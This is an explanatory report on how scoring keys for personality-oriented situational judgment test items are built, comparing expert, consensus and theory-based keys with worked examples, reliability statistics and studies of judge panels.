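# Scoring Keys for Scenario-Based Trait Items: Expert, Consensus, Empirical and Model-Assigned Keys

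## What a scoring key does in a scenario-based trait item

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes situations and asks the respondent to choose, rank or rate possible responses. Employers have used such tests for almost a century, mainly to predict how well applicants will do a job. Psychologists have since adapted them to measure personality traits, and researchers now give the same kind of item to large language models to describe how the models tend to behave. A scenario item consists of one situation, a question and the response options. The scoring key is the rule that assigns each option points on a trait, which gives a respondent's choice a numerical meaning.

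*Situational Judgment Tests as an Alternative Measure for Personality Assessment* (Mussel, Gatzka and Hewig, 2018) presents a German test. *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one complete item from it in English, in a machine translation offered only as an illustration. Respondents say what they would do if two colleagues started to laugh and whisper to each other partway through a talk the respondent was giving to the rest of the department.

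- A: wonder whether the last remark was funny, and glance down to check for something wrong with one's clothes (1 point)
- B: lose the thread and have to look at one's notes (1 point)
- C: carry on with the talk (0 points)
- D: stop for a moment and ask the two whether something was unclear (0 points)

The trait here is self-consciousness, roughly the readiness to feel watched and embarrassed. It is a facet, or narrower part, of neuroticism, which is one of the Big Five personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The rival HEXACO model has six traits, and its main addition is honesty-humility. It also includes openness to experience, conscientiousness and extraversion, but sets somewhat different boundaries for agreeableness and for emotionality, its counterpart to neuroticism. Whoever sets a key needs a description of both ends of the trait.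 For example, Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe people very low on honesty-humility as inclined to flatter others to get what they want, and a judge can use that description to recognize a low option.

The key for the laughing colleagues item is coarse. A and B earn the same point, although losing the thread of a talk is arguably the stronger sign of self-consciousness. Mussel and colleagues score D as a sign of low self-consciousness, which is open to dispute because a speaker who stops to question two whisperers may be self-assured or rattled.

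### From options to a trait score

The trait score is usually a sum. If $c_i$ is the option a respondent chooses on item $i$, and $k_i(c_i)$ is the number of points the key gives that option, the score is $T = \sum_i k_i(c_i)$. Mussel and colleagues' test has 110 items, 22 for each of five facets, so the score for a facet such as self-consciousness runs from 0 to 22. Some test makers report the average per item instead, which only rescales the score.

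Three short items can show the effect of one keyed option. The first is the item about the laughing colleagues, and the other two are invented. In the second, the respondent trips on the way into a full restaurant and may blush and want to leave (A, 1 point), go over the moment all through the meal (B, 1), laugh and walk on (C, 0) or sit down and read the menu (D, 0). In the third, the respondent notices a spelling mistake in a message just sent to forty people and may apologise to everyone (A, 1), reread the message several times (B, 1), send a one-line correction (C, 0) or leave it (D, 0). Suppose a second test maker decides that stopping the talk to question the whisperers, in the first item, is a sign of high self-consciousness, and changes only that option from 0 to 1.

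| Respondent | Colleagues | Restaurant | Message | Score, first key | Score, second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | D | A | C | 1 | 2 |
| Omar | C | B | D | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth | A | C | B | 2 | 2 |

Ines is now level with Ruth instead of Omar, although nobody has changed an answer. On a 22-item scale, the same change would still be worth one point, but that point would be a much smaller part of the range. A group's mean rises by the share of its members who chose D, so if 40% chose it, the mean rises by 0.4 points. Two groups that differ only in how often they pick D will therefore have different trait scores, by an amount that depends wholly on the key.

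Testing more people does not average out an error in the scoring key. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the US professional body for educational measurement, defines systematic error as one that consistently raises or lowers the scores of all or some test takers for reasons unrelated to what the test should measure. A miskeyed option, one assigned the wrong trait level, introduces this kind of error into the score of everyone who chooses it. If a language model picks that option on nearly every run, nearly every run is scored wrongly, and repeating the test does not correct the error.

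### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Most evidence about keys consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two sets of scores are related. Near 1, the scores rise and fall together closely. Near 0, they have little or no straight-line relation, and near −1, one rises as the other falls.

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator has to choose what counts as a repetition, such as other items, another day or other raters. Two kinds of reliability are common with SJTs. Internal consistency, usually reported as coefficient alpha, reflects how far the items of one test agree with each other. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from two sittings. For eight self-consciousness items that Li and colleagues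 had a language model write, alpha was .75 among 443 people, and the correlation between sittings two weeks apart was .58 among the 80 who returned. That correlation is not unusual for SJTs. *Development and validation of a HEXACO situational judgment test* (2019) reports two-week values between .55 and .74.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores, in this case that a person with a high total is self-conscious. One kind of evidence is agreement with another measure of the same trait. Li and colleagues' eight items correlated .68 with a standard questionnaire scale for self-consciousness. Another kind comes from a criterion, an outside measure used to build an empirical key or to test any key. Li and colleagues used depression as one criterion, and the items correlated .25 with it among 130 students.

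High reliability is weak evidence that a key is right. If every 1 and 0 in the eight-item test were swapped, each total $T$ would become $8 - T$. The gaps between people would stay the same size, so alpha would still be .75 and the retest correlation .58. Only the correlation with the questionnaire would change, from .68 to −.68. More generally, Lee and Harris note that systematic influences from outside the trait threaten validity but rarely play any part in estimates of reliability.

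### Trait keys and effectiveness keys

The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) points out that an SJT is a measurement method that can be used for many different attributes. Which attribute a score reflects depends largely on what the key rates. A trait key rates how much of a trait an option expresses, whether or not the option is a good response, while an effectiveness key rates how good the response is.

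Lievens and Schäpers (2020), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, print an item of each sort. In the first, several co-workers argue over who should do an unpleasant routine task. The correct answer is to set up a rota, because experts judged it the most effective solution; asking the supervisor to decide scores no points. The second, another item by Mussel and colleagues, measures self-discipline. It is early evening, and a presentation is due the next day. Staying at the office to finish or starting after a short break counts as high self-discipline, while relaxing in front of the television first or improvising at the meeting counts as low.

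The two keys are easy to confuse in the self-discipline item because the high-scoring options are also the ones most managers would recommend. A panel that judged effectiveness instead of the trait could still produce nearly the right key. In the item about the laughing colleagues, judges looking for the most effective response would probably favour carrying on or asking what was unclear, but both options earn 0 for self-consciousness. A composed speaker would therefore score at the top under the effectiveness key and at the bottom under the trait key. Anyone reading a published trait score should find out what the judges were asked to judge.

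SJTs ask respondents either what they would do or what they should do, and the wording affects what the scores measure. In the meta-analysis that the National Research Council cites, scores from "should do" tests correlated .32 with cognitive ability and only .10 to .20 with personality traits, while scores from "would do" tests correlated .17 with ability and .30 to .33 with agreeableness, emotional stability and conscientiousness. Trait tests therefore mostly ask "would", though they don't have to. Stephan Motowidlo and colleagues, whose work Lievens and Schäpers summarise, argued that people high on a trait tend to believe that actions expressing it are more effective. If so, respondents' opinions about effectiveness can reveal a trait, provided that the options carry trait labels. Agreeableness scores built this way correlated about .30 with self-ratings, and between .23 and .45 with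 the agreeableness that observers saw in role-plays.

Most research on SJTs given to people concerns effectiveness keys. In one taxonomy that Lievens and Schäpers report, 37.5% of the tests measured leadership skills and 9.56% measured basic personality tendencies. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, a paper on a test of dependability, still describes personality SJTs as rare. Someone building a trait key therefore has to rely on this larger literature, although only some of it applies to trait keys.

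The procedures for building a key do transfer. Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy (2019), who reviewed good practice for the US Air Force in *Literature Summary*, recommend writing more options than the test needs, having at least 15 experts rate each item, and using the ratings to decide what to keep. These steps apply whether the experts rate quality or trait level, though the review suggests using psychologists as raters for tests of psychological constructs. Rater agreement also matters for both kinds of key, because an option's points are doubtful if judges cannot agree on what it expresses. Both kinds can also be overfitted if they are derived from data, meaning that the key captures accidents of one sample along with real relationships. Cross-validation checks for this by applying the finished key to a second sample to see whether it still predicts.

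Under an effectiveness key, experts set a target and respondents gain points by coming close to it. A trait key has no such target or best answer, and a foolish response can be an excellent marker of a trait. Sullivan and colleagues advise writing options that vary in effectiveness, but in a trait item this variation gives respondents a reason unrelated to the trait for choosing an option. If the options that score high on the trait are also the sensible ones, a respondent who merely wants to look good will score high.

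Coefficient alpha averaged .57 across 129 samples in Sullivan and colleagues' review, and researchers usually attribute this low reliability to the mix of skills that a typical SJT covers. A test of one narrow facet isn't supposed to mix skills, so a low alpha there is a reason to check the items and the key.

### Response formats

The response format determines how much information the key can score. Picking one option is the simplest task and yields one data point per situation. Picking the most and least effective options yields two, ranking yields a complete ordering of the options, and rating yields one data point per option. In a study that Sullivan and colleagues cite, internal consistency was .24 when people picked one response, .60 when they picked the best and worst, and .73 when they rated them all. The questions were about effectiveness, but the advantage of more data points should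 hold for traits too.

Ratings are scored differently. The basic method under an effectiveness key is to measure how far each rating lies from the experts' average. Expert averages cluster near the middle of the scale, so respondents who learn to avoid extreme ratings score higher, by up to 1.57 standard deviations in one simulation. A trait key can avoid this problem by subtracting the average rating of the low options from that of the high ones. Someone who gives every option a 3 then gets a difference of zero, in the middle of the range. The key can also make finer distinctions than high and low. In a related method that Lievens and Schäpers describe, judges rate how strongly each action expresses a trait, respondents rate how likely they would be to take it, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

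Test makers must also decide which options to offer together. Mussel and colleagues offer two high and two low options for a single trait, and the TRAIT benchmark by Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, uses the same layout in 8,000 items for language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still uses this layout, printing a TRAIT item for extraversion in which two hearty ways of greeting an acquaintance count as high and two quiet ones as low. The layout lets respondents express the same level of a trait in two ways. But a respondent who answers at random will score about half the maximum, or 11 out of 22 on one of Mussel and colleagues' scales, so a middling total may reflect either a moderate trait or no consistent tendency.

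Other tests give each trait its own response option. For *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had experts write 20 police scenarios with six feasible responses each, one for every HEXACO trait, and then had a language model produce variants. The key for such an item labels each response with a trait instead of high or low. This complicates scoring, because a respondent who picks the conscientious response also passes over the honest one.

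### Who decides

The key for any of these formats can come from one of four sources. For an expert key, people chosen for their knowledge of the trait or the setting judge what each option is worth. A consensus key is based on the choices or judgments of most members of a broad group. An empirical key is based on how choosing each option relates to an outside measure in a sample of respondents. For a generator key, the language model that wrote the options also assigns their trait levels.

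Published work does not always use these terms this way. Sullivan and colleagues, for example, use "consensus-based scoring" for a key based on experts' pooled ratings, which this report calls an expert key. Lievens and Schäpers also list theoretical keys, which follow from a theory of what makes a response effective, and hybrids that combine two or more methods. Tests like Mussel and colleagues' usually use expert keys. Psychologists propose options for each level of the trait, then verify that the options express it.

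## Expert keys: choosing judges, collecting ratings and setting the key

The writer of a trait item already has a key in mind, because they wrote one option for a self-conscious speaker and another for a composed one. The test maker keeps an option only if expert judges, working separately, largely agree on what it expresses.

### Collecting the ratings

The work begins with a written definition of the trait. Judges with different ideas of self-consciousness will disagree about options for reasons unrelated to the options themselves. The definition should describe both ends of the trait, list any facets and distinguish the trait from neighbouring ones. Sullivan, Burgoyne and colleagues (2019), in *Review of Situational Judgment Test (SJT) Prototype Development Process and Materials*, examined an experimental leadership test for the US Air Force and recommended listing the behaviours that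 do and do not belong under each attribute. Several of the test's target competencies overlapped. For example, a scene in which a supervisor coaches a subordinate on getting along with a team member could count as developing others, taking care of people or building a team.

The judges should not have written the items, and they should not see the intended levels. A judge who knows that the author meant an option as high can usually find a reason to agree. The order of the options can also reveal the key (in the item about the laughing colleagues, both high options come first), so the test maker shuffles them. Each judge then works alone and rates how much self-consciousness each option expresses, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The instructions should state that a foolish action can earn a 5, because judges who are used to hiring tests may otherwise start rating how good the response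 is.

It helps to ask judges to explain their most extreme ratings in a sentence. In the Air Force review, Sullivan and colleagues point out that such explanations often expose ambiguous wording and help to defend the key if someone later challenges an item.

In a harder version of the task, known as retranslation, judges are not told the name of the trait either. They get a list of attributes and sort each option under the one it expresses. In *Source of Expertise in Scoring Key Development*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Quinn (2009) had 13 psychology graduate students sort the 189 options of a test of college performance into academic, social, and leadership or service behaviour. At least 70% of them agreed on a category for only 69 options, or 37%. The test's developers had not written the options to fit those three categories, so the figure is not a benchmark for a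 trait test, but it does suggest that a response to a situation seldom indicates a single attribute unless somebody designed it to.

### Turning ratings into levels

Suppose six judges rate the four options of the item about laughing colleagues, plus a fifth in which the speaker talks a little faster until the end. The fifth option and all the ratings are invented.

| Option | Six judges' ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Keyed level |
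|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks own clothes | 5, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 0.52 | High |
| B: loses the thread | 5, 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 4.83 | 0.41 | High |
| C: carries on | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 0.55 | Low |
| D: asks what was unclear | 2, 4, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 3.00 | 1.55 | Disputed |
| E: talks faster | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.17 | 0.41 | Middle |

The mean rating sets an option's level, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the mean, shows how closely the judges agree on that level. D and E have nearly the same mean, so a key built from means alone would treat them alike. But the judges agree that E, talking faster, is a middling response, whereas three of them take D as a sign of low self-consciousness and three as a sign of high.

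In the table, a mean of 4 or more counts as high, a mean of 2 or less counts as low, and a standard deviation above 1 counts as a dispute. These cutoffs are arbitrary, which is a good reason to fix them before collecting the ratings. When Sullivan and colleagues examined how the Air Force developers had cut their test from 60 scenarios to 25, they found that the developers had kept some options that failed the rule they appeared to be using and dropped others that met it. Sullivan and colleagues found no reason for these exceptions in the materials.

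Six judges are too few to support scoring B above A. A finer key that used the mean ratings as points would do so, giving B 4.83 and A 4.33, which fits the suspicion that losing the thread is the stronger sign. The Air Force developers compared options with a paired t-test, which checks whether the same judges rate one option above another consistently enough to rule out chance, and they required p < .01. For B against A, t is 1.46, below the 3.36 needed with six judges. A and B should earn the same point until more judges have rated them.

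Option D needs to be reworded or dropped. If the speaker stopped, "blushing," to question the whisperers, the judges would probably agree, but respondents would also see at once what the item measures. The Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO), whose staff wrote the Air Force review, cautions against transparent options in tests of a single attribute and against loaded words generally. Any revised option needs new ratings, because even slight rewording can change how judges see it. This is one reason to draft more options than the item will use. Sullivan and colleagues often draft seven to ten for an item that will end up with four or five.

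### Agreement and the size of the panel

A standard deviation measures how closely judges agree on one option. For the whole panel, test makers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between options with the disagreement between judges. Let $\sigma_o^2$ be the variance between options and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance that remains because judges order or space the options differently. The ICC for a single judge is $r = \sigma_o^2 / (\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. It is close to 1 when any one judge could stand in for the others, and close to 0 when a single judge's ratings give almost no information about the options.

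A key uses the average of $k$ judges. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability of the average is $\sigma_o^2 / (\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2/k)$. Written in terms of $r$, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$

This version of the ICC measures consistency, so it isn't lowered when one judge rates everything a point higher than the rest. A stricter version measures absolute agreement and counts such leniency as error. It matters when fixed cutoffs are used to turn mean ratings into levels, since a lenient panel could raise a middling option's mean above a cutoff.

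In the Air Force test, 49 senior non-commissioned officers rated how effective each option was. The ICC of their average ratings was .972 for consistency and .970 for absolute agreement, well above the .70 that researchers commonly require before averaging ratings and the .90 that Sullivan and colleagues cite for keys used in high-stakes decisions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the .972 implies an ICC of about .41 for a single officer. The table shows the expected ICCs for smaller panels of such judges, and for panels where a single judge's ICC is only .20.

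| Number of judges | Reliability if one judge's ICC is .41 | Reliability if one judge's ICC is .20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .41 | .20 |
| 5 | .78 | .56 |
| 10 | .88 | .71 |
| 12 | .89 | .75 |
| 15 | .91 | .79 |
| 49 | .97 | .92 |

HumRRO advises using 10 to 12 raters with varied perspectives, since outliers may skew the results of a smaller panel. This advice summarises a practitioner guide by Whetzel, Sullivan and McCloy (2020), who gave a minimum of 15 a year earlier. The table suggests that the difference is slight if judges agree about as well as the Air Force officers did, because 10 to 12 of them fall just short of .90 and 13 would reach it. With a single-judge ICC of .20, reaching .90 would take 36 judges. A test maker can therefore start with a dozen, calculate the ICC and recruit more if it is too low, though clarifying the options or the definition may be easier.

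A panel can have a high ICC and still disagree about individual options. The six invented judges have an ICC of .93 across the five options, enough to pass the stricter cutoff, although they disagree sharply on D. The other four options differ so much in their average ratings that this outweighs the disagreement over D. Without D, the ICC is .98. An ICC for a whole test can hide many disputed options in the same way, so it helps to report each option's standard deviation too.

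The Air Force officers also picked the best and worst option in each scenario, but they agreed much less on these picks. Even after the developers had removed options that rivalled the keyed ones, only 63% agreed on the best and 64% on the worst. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement and runs from 0 to 1, was .32 for both. This is compatible with the steadier mean ratings. A judge has to pick one option even when two seem almost equal, while the average of 49 ratings can be steady even if any one officer's ratings are imprecise. Before the developers removed the rival options, the option with the highest mean rating was also the clear favourite among the picks in only 82% of scenarios. Sullivan and colleagues advised the Air Force to score the test from the ratings.

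### Who counts as an expert

Averaging removes only the errors that judges make independently. Quinn argues that people in the same occupation or organisation tend to have similar personalities and experiences, partly because these groups attract and keep people who fit, so they may share ideas about which behaviour is good. If every judge on a panel prizes agreeableness, adding more judges of the same kind will make the average rating look more precise without reducing the bias.

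A dispute over a British medical test centred on which doctors were entitled to set the key. For some years the UK used an SJT to help allocate new doctors to their first hospital posts, and some questions asked candidates to rank five responses from most to least appropriate. Beesley, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Situational judgement tests*, put ten official practice questions to doctors and found frequent disagreement with the published answers. Fiona Patterson and two colleagues replied by clarifying which doctors had served as experts for the real test. Beesley's group then reanalysed their data using only the 49 senior doctors who worked closely with first-year doctors. The most common ranking among these doctors matched the official key on four of the ten questions, and more than half of them chose the official ranking on only one.

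Four of the six mismatches were minor. Five responses can be ranked in 120 ways, and in these four cases the doctors' most common ranking differed from the official one only by a swap of two neighbouring responses. The test gave partial credit for near misses, although Beesley and colleagues doubted that this made up for the subjectivity of the questions. The other two mismatches were more serious. On one question, the doctors' most common ranking put the officially worst response first and the officially best one last. Only six of the 49 doctors chose that ranking and four chose the official one, so there was hardly a consensus on which to base any key. According to the critics, a normal panel for this test had roughly seven to ten members, and two panels of that size could easily have settled on different answers.

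Restricting the panel to the right doctors did not remove the disagreement, and much of it came from asking for a complete order. Judges have an easier task when a trait key only separates high from low options. The argument over the British test later shifted to prediction and fairness. In *Evidence-based appraisal of situational judgement tests (revisited)*, Sahota, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), including Patterson, accused a different group of critics of misrepresenting the evidence on both. That evidence concerns whole test scores, and a test can predict well overall even if a few of its questions have untrustworthy keys.

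Some test makers have assumed that better-qualified judges do not make a better key. *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection* describes a test scored without expert ratings because earlier studies had found that novices and experts judge alike. Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*. They made three keys for one SJT of cross-cultural competence: one from novices recruited online, one from incumbents (people already in the job) and one from highly trained and experienced experts. They then compared how well scores from each key predicted outcomes in a year-long study of 350 people.

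The experts' key predicted better than either of the others. It also had incremental validity over the incumbents' key, since adding its scores improved the prediction. Highly qualified experts are expensive, but a cost-benefit analysis suggested that they may be worth the money in high-stakes settings. Martin-Raugh and colleagues claim only "some support" for this conclusion. It rests on one test of one competence, and with 350 people the margin of error around a single correlation is about .10 either way, although comparing keys applied to the same answers is more precise.

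Quinn had found no such advantage in the Michigan State thesis. In its main study, 28 graduate students, 28 resident advisers and 33 undergraduates rated the options of the college test for effectiveness. Quinn expected the graduate students to favour academic responses, the advisers to favour leadership and service, and the undergraduates to favour social responses. The groups differed significantly on seven of the 69 options that the earlier judges could classify, when chance alone would produce three or four. Quinn then scored the answers of 2,753 university applicants with each key. The scores correlated .31 or .32 with first-year grades whichever group supplied the key, and the three keys did not differ significantly on any other outcome either.

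The thesis is weak evidence that the choice of judges doesn't matter, because the three groups were so alike. The graduate students had better grades than the undergraduates, but the groups did not differ on any of the four personality traits Quinn measured, and they differed little in what they valued in a student. All three groups also knew college life firsthand. Cross-cultural competence probably depends more on knowledge that novices lack, which would explain why expertise helped there. If so, test makers should hire experts when the judgment requires knowledge that most people lack.

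Judges for a trait key need to know about personality. An experienced manager can say whether staying late to finish a presentation is wise, but may not distinguish self-discipline from fear of a bad review as the motive. The right judges for an effectiveness key also depend on the job. Sullivan and colleagues note that deciding alone may be effective for a senior leader but ill-advised for a junior one, so the Air Force would have to revisit its key before using the test at a lower rank. How much self-discipline an action expresses should depend less on rank. People who know the setting can still help, because a psychologist may not realize that an apparently bold act is routine in a police station. They can check that the situations are realistic and the options plausible, and leave the trait ratings to judges who have studied the trait.

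No study described here compares personality experts with other judges on a trait key, so this advice rests on reasoning and practice. A trained panel also does not guarantee a valid score. Quinn describes a 2006 test by Motowidlo, Hooper and Jackson with five items each for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They wrote options along the range of each trait, and graduate research assistants coded the options as high or low. Scores correlated with personality questionnaires for extraversion and agreeableness, but the correlation for conscientiousness was low and not significant.

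### Keys derived from a theory

Experts' ratings don't explain why an option earns its points. Some tests make little use of the reasons. The dependability test in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, for instance, compares each respondent's ratings with an expert profile. A test maker can instead start from an explicit theory and work out what it implies for every option. According to Sullivan and colleagues, such keys are rare because few SJTs have an underlying theory and the method often leads to obvious best answers.

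Aldrup, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Teachers’ Social-Emotional Competence*, built a scenario-based test for teachers. Each scenario describes a difficult moment with students and four reactions, and teachers rate from 1 to 5 how effective each reaction would be, either for making themselves feel better or for keeping a good relationship with the student. The researchers based each reaction on either a model of how people regulate their emotions, such as by rethinking the situation or brooding on it, or an established framework for good teacher-student interaction. A separate group of 37 teachers checked that the scenarios were realistic. The test uses an effectiveness key, but the method would also work for traits.

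The theory sorted the reactions into very effective, very ineffective and ambiguous ones. For a very effective reaction, a rating of 5 earned one point and a rating of 4 earned half a point, with the reverse for very ineffective ones. Ambiguous reactions were harder to score. The researchers first accepted any rating from 2 to 4 as correct, but the resulting items worked badly, so they then gave points for telling an ambiguous reaction apart from a clear one. A teacher earned a full point for rating a fairly good reaction at least two steps above a very bad one, and half a point for rating it one step above. Even so, the researchers had to discard 20 of these comparisons and two whole scenarios because data from 166 teachers showed that answers to them were barely related to the rest of the test.

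Thirteen school psychologists took the test as a check on the key. At least half of them gave the exact keyed answer on 79% of the scored elements for emotion regulation and 67% for relationship management, and on average they earned 79% and 72% of the possible points. Aldrup and colleagues call this a substantial overlap. It looks more modest beside the scores of trainee teachers in the same research, who averaged about 75% and 66%. Two groups of practising teachers scored lower than the trainees, at 67 to 72% for emotion regulation and 61 to 65% for relationship management. Perhaps the key favours people who have recently studied theories like those it is based on, although the trainees also took the test under supervision while the practising teachers took it online.

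Basing a key on a theory gives others a stated reason to dispute, which expert opinion alone does not. If a panel gives "asks what was unclear" an average of 3, people who disagree can only recruit another panel. A key could instead start from a definition of self-consciousness as worry about how one looks to others. Losing the thread would then count as high if the whispering makes the speaker feel watched, and asking the two colleagues a question would count as high only if the speaker suspects that they are laughing at the talk. Option D currently gives no motive, so the definition cannot settle its level any better than the judges could, but it does make clear that a rewritten option would have to state one.

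## Consensus keys: scoring by what most people choose or judge

A consensus key is based on the answers of ordinary people, and a test maker can usually find several hundred of them even when a dozen personality psychologists are unavailable. There are two kinds of consensus key, though published work tends to use the same name for both. For a choice-based key, people say what they would do, and each option earns points according to how many of them choose it. For a judgment-based key, people rate the options, for example on how much self-consciousness each one expresses, and the average rating determines each option's points.

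Suppose 100 office workers answer the item about the laughing colleagues. Sixty would carry on with the talk, 25 would ask the two what was unclear, 10 would check their clothes and 5 would lose the thread. If each option's score is the share of people who chose it, carrying on scores 0.60 and losing the thread scores 0.05, so the response that shows the most self-consciousness gets the lowest score. But if the same 100 people rated how much self-consciousness each option expresses, most would presumably rate losing the thread high, because people can recognize a trait in behaviour they wouldn't show themselves.

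The same reversal can affect a whole scale. Take a test in which every item has one high and one low option, and let $p$ be the share of the sample that chooses the high one. A respondent who picks the high option with probability $\theta$ can expect this score per item:

$E = \theta p + (1-\theta)(1-p) = (1-p) + \theta(2p-1)$

Moving from the bottom of the trait ($\theta = 0$) to the top ($\theta = 1$) therefore changes the score by $2p-1$. If 80% of the sample choose the high option, the change is +0.6, so people with more of the trait score higher. At 50% the trait makes no difference to the score, and at 30% the change is −0.4, so people with more of the trait score lower. A real test will mix all three kinds of item, and some will cancel others out. If the options cover several levels and most people choose a middle one, respondents at both ends lose points. A choice-based key measures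 how typical a respondent is, which matches the trait only when most people are high on it.

A judgment-based trait key avoids this problem if the crowd understands the trait. "Self-conscious" means roughly the same to a psychologist as to anyone else, but an untrained rater could easily take "openness" to mean frankness. So the crowd needs the same written definition as an expert panel, and the test maker can turn the crowd's ratings into levels in the same way as the panel's.

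Most research on consensus scoring concerns a third case, tests in which respondents rate how effective or appropriate each option is. Their pooled ratings then become the effectiveness key used to score the same respondents.

### Proportion, mode and distance scoring

Three scoring rules are common. Suppose ten people rate how likely they would be to check their clothes, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Four answer 1, three answer 2, and one person each answers 3, 4 and 5. Let $n$ be the number of people, $n_r$ the number who gave rating $r$, $m$ the most common rating and $\bar{r}$ the mean. A respondent who answers $r$ scores:

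- Proportion scoring: $s(r) = n_r / n$
- Mode scoring: $s(r) = 1$ if $r = m$, and 0 otherwise
- Distance scoring: $s(r) = -|r - \bar{r}|$

Here the most common rating is 1 and the mean is 2.2.

| Rating given | People | Proportion score | Mode score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.8 |

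The best answer depends on the scoring rule. A rating of 1 scores highest under proportion and mode scoring, but under distance scoring it comes third, behind 2 and 3. The person who answered 5 is probably the most self-conscious of the ten, but gets the lowest score, or ties for it, under every rule.

Each rule has variants. Some researchers square the distances, which penalizes large ones more heavily. Under plain proportion scoring, the best answer to a contested item may earn only 0.4 points. In *Criterion scores, construct validity and reliability of a web-based instrument*, Elvén, Hochwälder and colleagues (2018) avoided this by dividing each option's votes by the votes for the most popular option. If 10 of their 14 physiotherapy experts chose one option, 3 another and 1 a third, the options earned 1, 0.3 and 0.1 points.

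Mode scoring tends to disadvantage small groups. Barchard and Russell, in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, show that when a large and a small group favour different answers, the large group usually sets the key and the small group's average falls. In one of their examples, half of a group choose the first option, a quarter the second and an eighth each of the others. The group averages .50 when the key is its own most common answer, but .25 when the key comes from a group that most often chooses the second option. Under proportion scoring, its average is nearly the same with its own key (.344) as with a key from a group that splits 40 to 60 between the first two options (.350).

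Barchard and Russell recommend proportion scoring for this reason, but warn that it too can favour the larger group when members of each group agree strongly with one another but the two groups disagree. They expect such splits mainly on questions about values, beliefs and interests. Trait items that ask what people would do seem closer to these questions than to ability items with a correct answer.

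Scoring groups separately is one way around the problem. In *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians*, Aylott, Finn and Tiffin (2023) asked 109 clinicians how appropriate various actions were, and gave them a point for each answer that matched the most common one in their own group, either nurses or allied health professionals. For the 69 clinicians with supervisor ratings, the scores predicted rated professionalism with a standardized coefficient of .31. The scores were not associated with ratings from other colleagues, and internal consistency was only .45 on one form of the test and .38 on the other. Scoring by the most common answer can evidently capture something useful when the question is what a profession considers appropriate, but separate keys also assume that the groups are equally competent.

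### Standardizing each person's ratings

Distance scoring favours people who avoid extreme ratings. Suppose a group's average ratings of the four options in the laughing colleagues item are 2.2, 1.8, 4.0 and 3.5. Lena answers 1, 1, 5, 5 and Tom answers 2, 2, 4, 4. Both rank the options the same way, with the last two above the first two, but Lena's ratings lie a total of 4.5 points from the averages and Tom's only 0.9.

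To remove the difference, the test maker subtracts each person's mean from their ratings and divides the results by that person's standard deviation. Lena and Tom both have a mean of 3, but her standard deviation is 2 and his is 1, so both sets of ratings become −1, −1, 1, 1. The test maker standardizes the key as well, and Lena and Tom then get the same score. In practice, the mean and standard deviation come from all the options in the test, not just four.

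If the distances are squared, this is equivalent to scoring by correlation. For $n$ options, the sum of squared differences between two standardized profiles is $2n(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between them. A score can then rise only if the pattern of the respondent's ratings matches the pattern of the key more closely.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing the validity of situational judgment tests*, compared five scoring rules using 139 managers' ratings of the effectiveness of 157 responses to management problems. The managers were in China. One of these rules, dichotomous scoring, gives a point if the respondent's rating is on the same side of the midpoint as the group's average.

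| Scoring rule | Correlation with use of extreme ratings | Correlation with rated job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | −.65 | .13 |
| Standardized distance | .02 | .22 |
| Dichotomous | −.05 | .15 |
| Mode | .23 | .26 |
| Proportion | .16 | .25 |

Under raw distance scoring, a manager's tendency to choose 1s and 5s strongly affected the score, and standardizing removed this effect. The differences in how well the scores predicted job performance were not significant in a sample of this size. These differences give some reason to avoid raw distances but no firm basis for choosing among the other four methods.

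Standardizing can also discard real information. On a test where every option expresses high self-consciousness, a person's average rating is the trait score, and subtracting it would remove almost all the information about the trait. The method therefore needs a balance of options that express high and low levels of the trait. A technical report from the US Army Research Institute describes an alternative that keeps three separate numbers for each respondent: how well the pattern of ratings matches the key, how much of the scale the person uses, and how high the ratings are overall.

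### The case for scoring without certified experts

In *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005) argue that in some fields nobody can say who the experts are. They imagine testing the vocabulary of American colonists before Noah Webster compiled his dictionary. English professors at Oxford, who might have seemed the obvious judges, would probably have resisted words such as "skunk" and "hickory", so a survey of educated colonists would have given a fairer key. Legree and colleagues think that driving safety, leadership and emotional intelligence are similar, because people learn about them from experience and nobody has written the definitive reference.

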